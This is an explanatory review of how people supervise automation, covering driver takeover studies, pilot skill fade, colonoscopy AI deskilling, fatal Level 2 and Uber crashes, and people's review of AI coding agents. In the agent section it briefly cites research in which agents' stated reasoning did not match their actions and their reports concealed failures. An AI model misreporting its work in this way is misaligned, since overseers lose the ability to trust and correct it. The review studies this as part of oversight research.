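Takeover times provide little information about what happens between seeing an obstacle and acting on it. In that step, a supervisor must judge whether the car will deal with the obstacle, whereas a person driving by hand knows that nobody else will. Victor and colleagues studied that judgement on a Swedish test track with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees who did not work on automation.

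The test car steered itself almost perfectly for about 30 minutes behind another car, mostly at 70 kilometres an hour. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers had been able to see the object briefly when they were 14 seconds away from it, and they were about three seconds away after the swerve.

In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received only short instructions to supervise the car, which braked by itself for the dummy. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one looked away for almost 40. One was asleep when the dummy appeared. Only one driver took the wheel and steered before the car braked.

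In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the object, and the researchers tried to make drivers better supervisors. Drivers got a warning if they looked away too long, and they either read a manual that explained their responsibilities or took a half-hour lesson. In the lesson, drivers saw a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle and were told that they would have to brake or steer themselves. Half the drivers who took the lesson also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

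| Preparation | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Manual and reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 |
| Lesson and reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 |
| Lesson and reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

The reminders got drivers to keep their eyes on the road and, when told to, their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit an object they had looked at. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands on the wheel during the 15 seconds before the collision.

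Many of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to brake or steer for them. Of the 16 who crashed after taking the lesson, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver had been about to steer round the rubbish bag but stopped, thinking the car would do it. Across both experiments, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't.

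Drivers must look at a hazard to respond to it, but looking is a poor measure of readiness because they may be waiting for the car to respond first. Often their only clear sign that the car won't act is that it hasn't acted yet, and by then much of the time to respond has passed.

Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed the lesson. A recent mistake by the car did not reliably make people more alert either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane about 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five hit the bag.

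Where people looked still made some difference. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. Seven of those who crashed also said that they had not noticed the object, or were not sure they had, until the car in front swerved. Their eyes had been on it earlier, so some may have looked without taking it in. The researchers think a wrong prediction is the better explanation, but they did not test the two explanations against each other.

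The 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on real roads, because there were no other cars, two experimenters were on board, and a few drivers said they had thought a collision in a controlled test would be harmless. The researchers asked about trust after the event, when drivers who had crashed had good reason to say that the car had seemed trustworthy. No group drove by hand, so some of the crashes might have happened without automation. The other 72% avoided the object, many of them easily. With 30 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from holding the wheel.

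In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) looked more closely at the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed were slower at every stage, from their first look of surprise to steering and braking, and all of them had reported high trust in the car. Having to hold the wheel did not make drivers respond sooner. In a later experiment with more advanced automation, drivers had already taken back control when they met a similar obstacle, and they clearly understood that they had to deal with it themselves. This supports the explanation based on expectation, since the confusion seems to arise when a driver and a car are both partly in charge.

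### What airline pilots forget

A driver can lose track of a situation in minutes. Skills fade more slowly, but Bainbridge predicted that operators who seldom took control would have lost some of their skill by the time they needed it. Pilots are a good test of her prediction because many learned to fly with little automation and then spent years supervising automated systems.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying experience, most of it in aircraft with computers that managed the route. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation in turn to test the pilots' handling of the aircraft separately from the thinking that goes with it.

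The pilots could still handle the aircraft well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to move the controls. Yet when they flew an arrival without either, they went off course on only one of 48 occasions. They had more trouble keeping to their speed, particularly when they broke off a landing and climbed away, but the researchers described their handling as rusty at worst.

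The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. Only one of the 16 got through the exercise without a significant error. Four never began a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, three went below the minimum safe altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. They could operate the radio equipment, but had more difficulty keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the flight computer normally did for them.

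The researchers also introduced faults in the instruments and secretly disabled the system that would have reported them. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. All the pilots noticed, yet 15 followed the false readings until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Half of the pilots got no more than two such warnings before they sorted out the problem, and the other half got between four and 13.

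An experiment from 1971 found a similar contrast. Pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their ability to handle the controls but forgot many procedures. Supervising an autopilot could in principle protect procedural skills, because a pilot who follows what the computer is doing practices navigation without touching the controls. To find out whether pilots did this, Casner and colleagues asked them every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76).

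The researchers suggest that pilots whose minds wander while the automation is flying let their thinking skills decay. But their minds may also have wandered during the tests, which would cause errors directly. With only 16 pilots, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Nobody had tested the pilots before they began using automation, so the study shows which skills were weak but doesn't prove that automation weakened them. The co-pilot, who was part of the experiment, withheld the help that a colleague would normally give.

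### Detection rates among colonoscopists

A study of doctors performing colonoscopies, which are examinations of the large bowel with a camera, includes the earlier measurement that the pilot study lacked. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. One common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

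Four Polish clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

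The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If the software caused it, then in about one patient in 17, doctors were missing growths they would have found a few months earlier. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

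Other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed places to patients on their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more hurried or more tired, and the patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking. Rates fell most in the two clinics where they had started highest, as would be expected if those clinics' early results had been partly luck.

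The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 22.4% of those without AI in the same period and 28.4% before they had the software. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could lower both later rates, but so could a real loss of skill, if the doctors had become worse at searching and the software made up for only part of it. The study cannot separate these explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

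Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, they would be looking less hard, which is closer to complacency than to forgetting and might be easier to reverse.

Later research has not replicated the result. One Japanese hospital put detection software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, and researchers who compared more than 4,700 matched examinations saw no sign that doctors' skills had declined. That study was not randomised either, and it covered only one hospital. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI only in the Polish study.

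Much larger studies have measured how doctors perform while using AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where doctors at all skill levels found adenomas more often with AI. That is good for patients while the software is running, but it doesn't show how a hospital's doctors would perform when the software fails. The Polish result is best treated as an early warning. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to months with and without AI, then tested all of them without it, would provide much better evidence.

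### Air France 447

The crash of an Air France Airbus A330 on 1 June 2009 involved a sudden handover, poor awareness and lack of practice. The aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the French investigators' final report of 2012, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the aircraft cruised at 35,000 feet. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and the automatic throttle disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest a few minutes earlier, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night.

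The aircraft was still flying normally, and reliable speed readings came back within about a minute. If the co-pilots had kept the nose and the engine power roughly where they were, they would have been safe. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A pilot must lower the nose to recover from a stall, but this co-pilot kept pulling it up for most of the descent.

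The co-pilots noticed at once that they had lost their speed readings, but they did not work out what the aircraft was doing as a result. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. The warning then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to bring the problem back. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, but he did not recognise the stall either. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there.

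The aircraft hit the sea nearly four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Don Norman points out that pilots, unlike drivers, usually have minutes to work out what is wrong. This crew did, but the extra time could not help them because they had misunderstood the situation from the start. Crews on other flights had also lost their speed readings and kept control, so the fault did not make the crash inevitable. In Casner's simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, as the Air France crew needed to do, but pilots in an experiment know that something is likely to go wrong.

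## How drivers behave with partly automated cars

Most takeover experiments last an hour or two. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how drivers change over several weeks as they get used to a partly automated car. They lent volunteers a car with cameras in the cabin for a month and asked them to use it as their own.

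### A month with a partly automated Volvo

In the first trial, ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system designed for drivers to use with their hands on the wheel. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling a phone or the car's controls, or had both hands off the wheel. At first, drivers were disengaged about as often with Pilot Assist as without it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that disengagement with Pilot Assist had more than doubled after a month. After correcting mistakes in how they had coded the video, the researchers put the increase at more than threefold.

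In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) added 19 drivers to the original ten. Volvo had updated the software twice in the meantime, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. They looked only at motorway driving, and counted drivers as distracted when they were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

| Drivers | Pilot Assist driving analysed, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time distracted when driving by hand, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
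|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 1.6 and 1.0 hours | 5.7% and 18.8% | 12.1% and 16.8% |
| Ten after the first update | 2.4 and 0.6 hours | 7.4% and 24.7% | 12.8% and 9.6% |
| Nine after the second update | 18.0 and 7.9 hours | 31.8% and 33.7% | 15.2% and 18.7% |

The first two groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at the start, and more distracted by the end. This apparent growth in complacency is based on very little driving. The original ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only one analysed hour in the second half of the month, and the uncertainty range for the threefold rise in their odds of distraction includes no change.

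The share of time they let go of the wheel changed more clearly, from 0.5% to 6.2%, or about four minutes in that hour. IIHS's correction gives the rise over the month as 17-fold. But in the later analysis, the odds of letting go in the last two weeks were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as when driving by hand, and about ten times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

The second group almost never let go of the wheel, but spent 24% of their later Pilot Assist time on things like eating and grooming, up from 1%. The 24% amounts to only about nine minutes, so one or two long meals could account for much of it.

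The third group provided four-fifths of the Pilot Assist driving. They were distracted for about a third of that time from the beginning, twice as much as when driving by hand, and this hardly changed over the month. If complacency explains their distraction, it developed in days or less. But these drivers also drove more on motorways than the others, their training stressed the system's benefits more than its limits, and their cars had newer software. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and they might have been distracted on the quiet stretches that suit automation even without it.

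*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reviews other studies on public roads with similar results. In several of them, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Level 2 systems than without them. In one, drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system, which could steer for longer without a break, than with an older one from the same maker. This behavior could make a driver and a better system less safe together than a driver and a worse one, although the study did not measure crashes.

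Some owners also misunderstand what their car's system can do. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, owners of three makes of car said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on, and thought it was safer to do them with it on than off. The share who were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the make.

### Learning to silence a reminder

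Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with warnings. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 drivers who had never used partial automation responded to these warnings during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and received 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles.

At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, a small icon and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen. If the driver did not respond within about 15 seconds, a tone usually sounded. If the driver still did not respond, more tones followed, and finally the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

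| Week | Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers triggered more reminders as the weeks went by but let fewer of them escalate. After the first week, they also silenced reminders about half a second sooner. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the last column mostly reflects that driver's behavior. Another driver tried to switch Autopilot back on two seconds after being locked out.

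Meanwhile, drivers kept their hands on the wheel less often. They had at least one hand on it at the start of 80% of warnings in the first week and 43% in the fourth. In the seconds around each warning, they also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities.

Negative reinforcement, in which people repeat an action because it makes something unpleasant stop, could produce this pattern. The flashing light is mildly unpleasant, and the driver can stop it by nudging the wheel but not by looking at the road. Each reminder therefore gives the driver practice at nudging the wheel, whether or not the driver also looks up. With repetition, the driver learns how long the light can flash before the tone starts and roughly how long a nudge will keep the light off, and can then read a phone between nudges.

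The reminders also gave careful drivers the wrong lesson. About half of the initial reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. These drivers could prevent a reminder by jiggling the wheel, but not by holding it properly. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people will jiggle the wheel if the car teaches them that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

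The driver in a fatal Autopilot crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016 had needed to nudge the steering wheel very few times to keep the system on. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and its sensor detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

Mueller and colleagues examined only the warnings and the ten seconds on either side of them, so the study cannot show how attentive people were during the rest of the drive. It also had no comparison with manual driving. Some of the increase in reminders might be harmless, because responding to a light every few miles is less tiring than pressing constantly on the wheel, but the extra glances away are harder to excuse. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers who learn a system's rules this quickly could also learn safer habits from better rules.

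### Evidence that drivers stay alert

An earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), reached a more favourable conclusion about Autopilot drivers. Lex Fridman and colleagues recorded 21 Teslas over about 323,000 miles, about 112,000 of them on Autopilot. They examined nearly 19,000 times when Autopilot was switched off, and picked out those in which the driver took over to deal with a tricky situation. They concluded that the drivers had remained "functionally vigilant", meaning that they noticed trouble and took over when they needed to, whatever else they did the rest of the time.

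This result conflicts with the later trials less than it seems to. Fridman and colleagues measured whether drivers responded to problems, while the IIHS trials measured what drivers did with their eyes and hands. Someone can glance at a phone hundreds of times and still catch every problem that happens to arise. The Autopilot of those years also needed help often, which gave drivers practice and reminded them that it made mistakes. Fridman's drivers had chosen to use a Tesla early in the system's history, and many probably knew its weaknesses, whereas the volunteers in Mueller's study were new to partial automation.

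The study also starts from the moments when drivers took over, so it will tend to miss the moments when they should have and didn't, unless a crash followed. And 112,000 miles is too short to rule out rare failures. Even if no driver had failed in that distance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one failure every 37,000 miles. By comparison, the National Safety Council's highest estimate for ordinary driving is one crash per 141,000 miles.

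IIHS has also published favourable evidence. Loveday's news report *IIHS: Level 2 Systems Like Tesla Autopilot May Increase Driver Awareness* (2021) describes an experiment in which motorway drivers encountered a vehicle with a large pink teddy bear on the back. Drivers who were used to a Level 2 system and had it switched on were the most likely to remember the bear, while those who were new to the system and had it switched on were the least likely. Experience with the system may therefore free some drivers to look around, but noticing a bear is easier than judging whether the car will brake for a stopped lorry.

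Reagan and colleagues also cite research in which drivers, after six weeks of practice, had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it. This does not fit the idea that automation makes every driver relax. However, workload with automation fell over the six weeks on simple motorways, where people use these systems most.

Together, these studies suggest that many drivers supervise well enough to handle the problems they regularly meet. They do not show what happens when a car that has worked well for months meets something it cannot detect.

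### The BlueCruise crashes

Two crashes in early 2024 show how supervision can fail in that situation. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system alerts drivers who look away for five continuous seconds. At the time, a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the five-second count.

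The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. A 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston at about 75 miles an hour, 5 over the limit, and following the car's directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane, possibly because its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit. The road was straight, dry and lit, and a driver approaching at that speed could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. Shortly before, a woman in another car had come up behind the Honda and changed lanes in time.

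The NTSB reconstructed where the Ford driver was looking from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 29 | Alert for looking away from the road |
| 8 | Second alert for looking away |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Looking at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Looking at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Looking at the central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Looking at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Looking at the central screen |
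| 0.2 to 0 | Looking at the road |

The driver looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, and looked at it for one of the last five. The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because he never looked away for five seconds at a stretch.

The second alert came when the Ford was about 270 metres from the Honda. The Ford's driver had to look at the road to silence it, and he could still have stopped if he had braked hard within the next five seconds. He evidently looked up, but not for long enough to see that the Honda was stationary. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Neither he nor the car braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died.

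The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a motorway, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman approached in her Ford at 72 miles an hour, through roadworks where the limit was 45. A driver in front of her swerved round the stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford struck the Elantra without braking or steering and killed both men, one standing in the road and the other getting out of his car.

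The driver had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system recorded her gaze as on the road and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably a phone. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and found that the system classed looking at a phone there as looking through the windscreen.

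She had also been drinking, and had traces of cannabis in her blood. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test three and a half hours later. The legal limit was 0.08. The monitoring system could not detect alcohol or cannabis use because Ford had built it to detect only distraction.

At 71 miles an hour, the bend in the road left her about five seconds to see the Elantra, and the swerving car may have blocked her view for part of that time. At the speed limit, she would have had nearly eight seconds. A lower speed would also have made her car's emergency braking more likely to help.

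Neither car's systems were likely to prevent the crash. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but it acts only when the camera and radar together indicate a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors did not detect the stationary Elantra until 0.4 seconds before impact. Ford had also programmed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 miles an hour, because sensors at long range can mistake signs and bridges for cars, and needless sudden braking is dangerous. The owner's manual warned of other limits but not this one. A driver could therefore use the system for thousands of miles, watch it slow smoothly behind moving traffic, and reasonably expect it to do the same for a stopped car.

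The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. The evidence for this is stronger in the San Antonio crash. Police found no signs that the driver had been drinking, and he had owned the car for almost 12,000 miles, so unfamiliarity cannot explain why he stared at the navigation screen. But people also do this when driving by hand, and nobody can know whether he would have looked at the screen for as long without BlueCruise. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was speeding and was probably using a phone, so she might well have crashed in an ordinary car.

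Ford similarly noted that alcohol had impaired one of the two drivers, and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters on the day of the NTSB's hearing. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that both crashes would still have occurred with Ford's updated version of the system.

### A paid supervisor in Tempe

Private drivers are not paid to supervise a car, and most get little training. But pay and training may not be enough to prevent a fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car did all the driving itself, and Uber employed a trained operator to sit at the wheel and intervene if it made a mistake.

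According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. When it identified a collision as imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, a built-in delay prevented the car from braking for another second. Uber had added the delay to prevent needless emergency stops. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

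The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was therefore the only effective safeguard. She had looked down for about five seconds, looked up about one second before the impact, and braked after it. Records showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Vasquez had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Managers could have reviewed the video from inside the car but rarely did. Vasquez's job and other people's lives depended on her watching the road, but after so many trips each glance may have seemed pointless.

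### Does partial automation change crash rates?

These investigations, like the airline accident record, leave out trips where a system prevented a crash, so researchers also need to compare crash rates.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, compares insurance claims for cars that have a feature with claims for similar cars that lack it. In its 2020 article, IIHS wrote that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, may have some safety benefit beyond that of automatic braking. But neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown a similar benefit from adding automatic lane centring, the feature that turns adaptive cruise control into partial automation.

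A later IIHS study examined crash rates for 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013 to 2017 BMWs. According to the NTSB, cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less than the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as headlight quality. IIHS concluded that Level 2 systems are mainly a convenience. The NTSB accepts that automatic braking and collision warnings prevent crashes, but questions whether Level 2 systems add any further benefit.

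These comparisons could miss a fairly large effect on crash risk while the system is on, because drivers have it switched off most of the time. The nine heaviest users in the Volvo trials had Pilot Assist on for about 35% of their motorway hours, and motorways carry about a third of American traffic. A driver who matched both figures would use the system for roughly 12% of all miles. If it halved the risk of a crash whenever it was on, the car's overall crash rate would fall by only about 6%, and if it doubled the risk, the rate would rise by about 12%. Both changes would be smaller in practice, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

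Carmakers know when their systems are on, so in principle they could produce better crash statistics. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, and gave an American average of one for every 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures mean that driving with Autopilot leads to about one-ninth as many crashes per mile as average.

A system that had no effect could produce the same gap. Suppose that people crash once in 2 million miles on motorways and once in 500,000 miles on other roads, and that a third of all driving is on motorways. The average is one crash in about 667,000 miles. If drivers use the system only on motorways and it changes nothing, they will crash once in 2 million miles with it on, which makes driving with the system look three times as safe as the average.

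Now suppose the national figure includes every crash police record, while the company counts only those that set off an airbag or similar restraint. If one in three recorded crashes is that severe, the apparent advantage grows to nine times. These rates are made up, but both differences are real. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, and Tesla counts only crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed.

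The cars and drivers differ too. The average American car is over 12 years old and lacks many of a new Tesla's crash-avoidance features, and people who buy new cars differ from other drivers in age and income. Drivers also switch the system off, or leave it off, in heavy rain or confusing traffic, so the hardest miles count as manual driving. A fair comparison would match trips by road, conditions, type of driver and car model. Outside researchers cannot make that comparison without mileage data that carmakers mostly keep private.

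Federal crash reports do not provide the missing information. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35.

Much of this contrast probably reflects how the companies find out about crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

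So far, there is no good evidence that partial automation either reduces or increases crashes overall. Reagan and colleagues also consider the net effect unclear. They think a driver who is eating or using a phone should be safer with the system's help than without it, all else being equal, but that this benefit could disappear if the system leads people to do such things more often. The crash data are too crude to show which effect is larger.

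### The inquiries of 2026

When the NTSB published its findings in March 2026, NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending. A device from a company called Comma also drew federal attention that year. It sits behind the windscreen and sends steering and speed commands to the car, which lets people add partial automation to a car they already own. Because the carmaker did not build the system that the driver must supervise, the car's manual is no guide to what the system will miss.

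Regulators also received a complaint about Tesla drivers sleeping at the wheel. One complaint cannot show how common this is, but it is plausible that it happens. One driver in Victor's test-track experiment fell asleep even with researchers in the car, and a resting hand may register as attention if the sensor measures only force on the wheel.

In a Texas crash, the driver's foot on the accelerator had overridden the system. Designers generally let the driver's pedal take priority over the automation, because drivers who press it normally mean to speed up. In Ford's cars, for example, the driver can override automatic emergency braking by steering or pressing the accelerator. The override becomes dangerous when the car keeps steering itself, because the driver may assume it is still controlling its speed and will brake.

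The same kind of confusion contributed to a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. A Tesla driver reaching for a dropped phone kept his foot on the accelerator, and the car ran through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. In 2025 a jury found the driver mainly responsible but assigned a third of the blame to Tesla. Under NHTSA's reporting rule, such a crash counts as involving partial automation, even though the driver was controlling the speed.

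## How people review the work of AI agents

A driver who supervises a partly automated car sees the same road as the car and may have only seconds to act. A programmer who supervises an AI agent usually has more time, because the agent waits for approval or the finished work stays in a file until somebody accepts it. The programmer's main difficulty is knowing what to look at. An agent adding a feature to a program may read dozens of files, run commands, change code in several places, test the result and write a summary in a few minutes.

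Programmers supervise agents in two ways, and many use both. With step approval, the agent asks for permission before taking an action such as deleting a file. With inspection, the agent works alone and the programmer looks at the result.

An AI agent can produce work faster than anyone can read it. Suppose an agent writes 600 lines of code in ten minutes and a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour. Checking the code then takes two hours, twelve times as long as writing it. *Running auto mode in production*, by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes human review of every command as a bottleneck once an agent works for hours or several agents run at once.

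Bainbridge's point about uncheckable decisions applies well to this job, because faulty code often looks as tidy as correct code. The supervisor also depends partly on the agent's account of what it did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' stated reasoning did not match what had driven their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures.

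### How much agents do without help

Agents now write most of the code at some large companies, but people still direct and correct them. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and notes that people remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated.

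METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, could succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

These figures are compatible because they count different things. An agent can write every line of a change even if a person had to redirect the agent twice. Google's figures come from its own work, so they may not apply to a small firm with older software.

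A supervisor has plenty of reasons to stay alert when an agent fails at half of its longer tasks. But many of those failures are obvious, because the program crashes or a test fails. The rate that matters for review is that of silent defects, which are errors that no test or warning reveals. This rate could be low even when the overall failure rate is high.

### An experiment with silent defects

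In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well people find silent defects. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, it made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, its code had a silent defect and passed the checks.

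Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They did the tasks in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind per round, and saw their results after the first round.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). One participant did not work on the last task with a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

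| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average time | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes | 4.08 |
| Report the state of each machine | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes | 4.00 |
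| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes | 4.50 |

The 39% is therefore an average over six particular errors, and six others could have given a very different figure. The tasks were also tiny compared with real software, where a defect may depend on several files. But programmers usually know their own software better than these participants knew the tasks, and have more to lose from a mistake. One participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

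Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they resolved.

The researchers traced what people did in each task, and their counts show where the 43 misses arose.

| What happened | Defects missed |
|---|---|
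| The person relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The person checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
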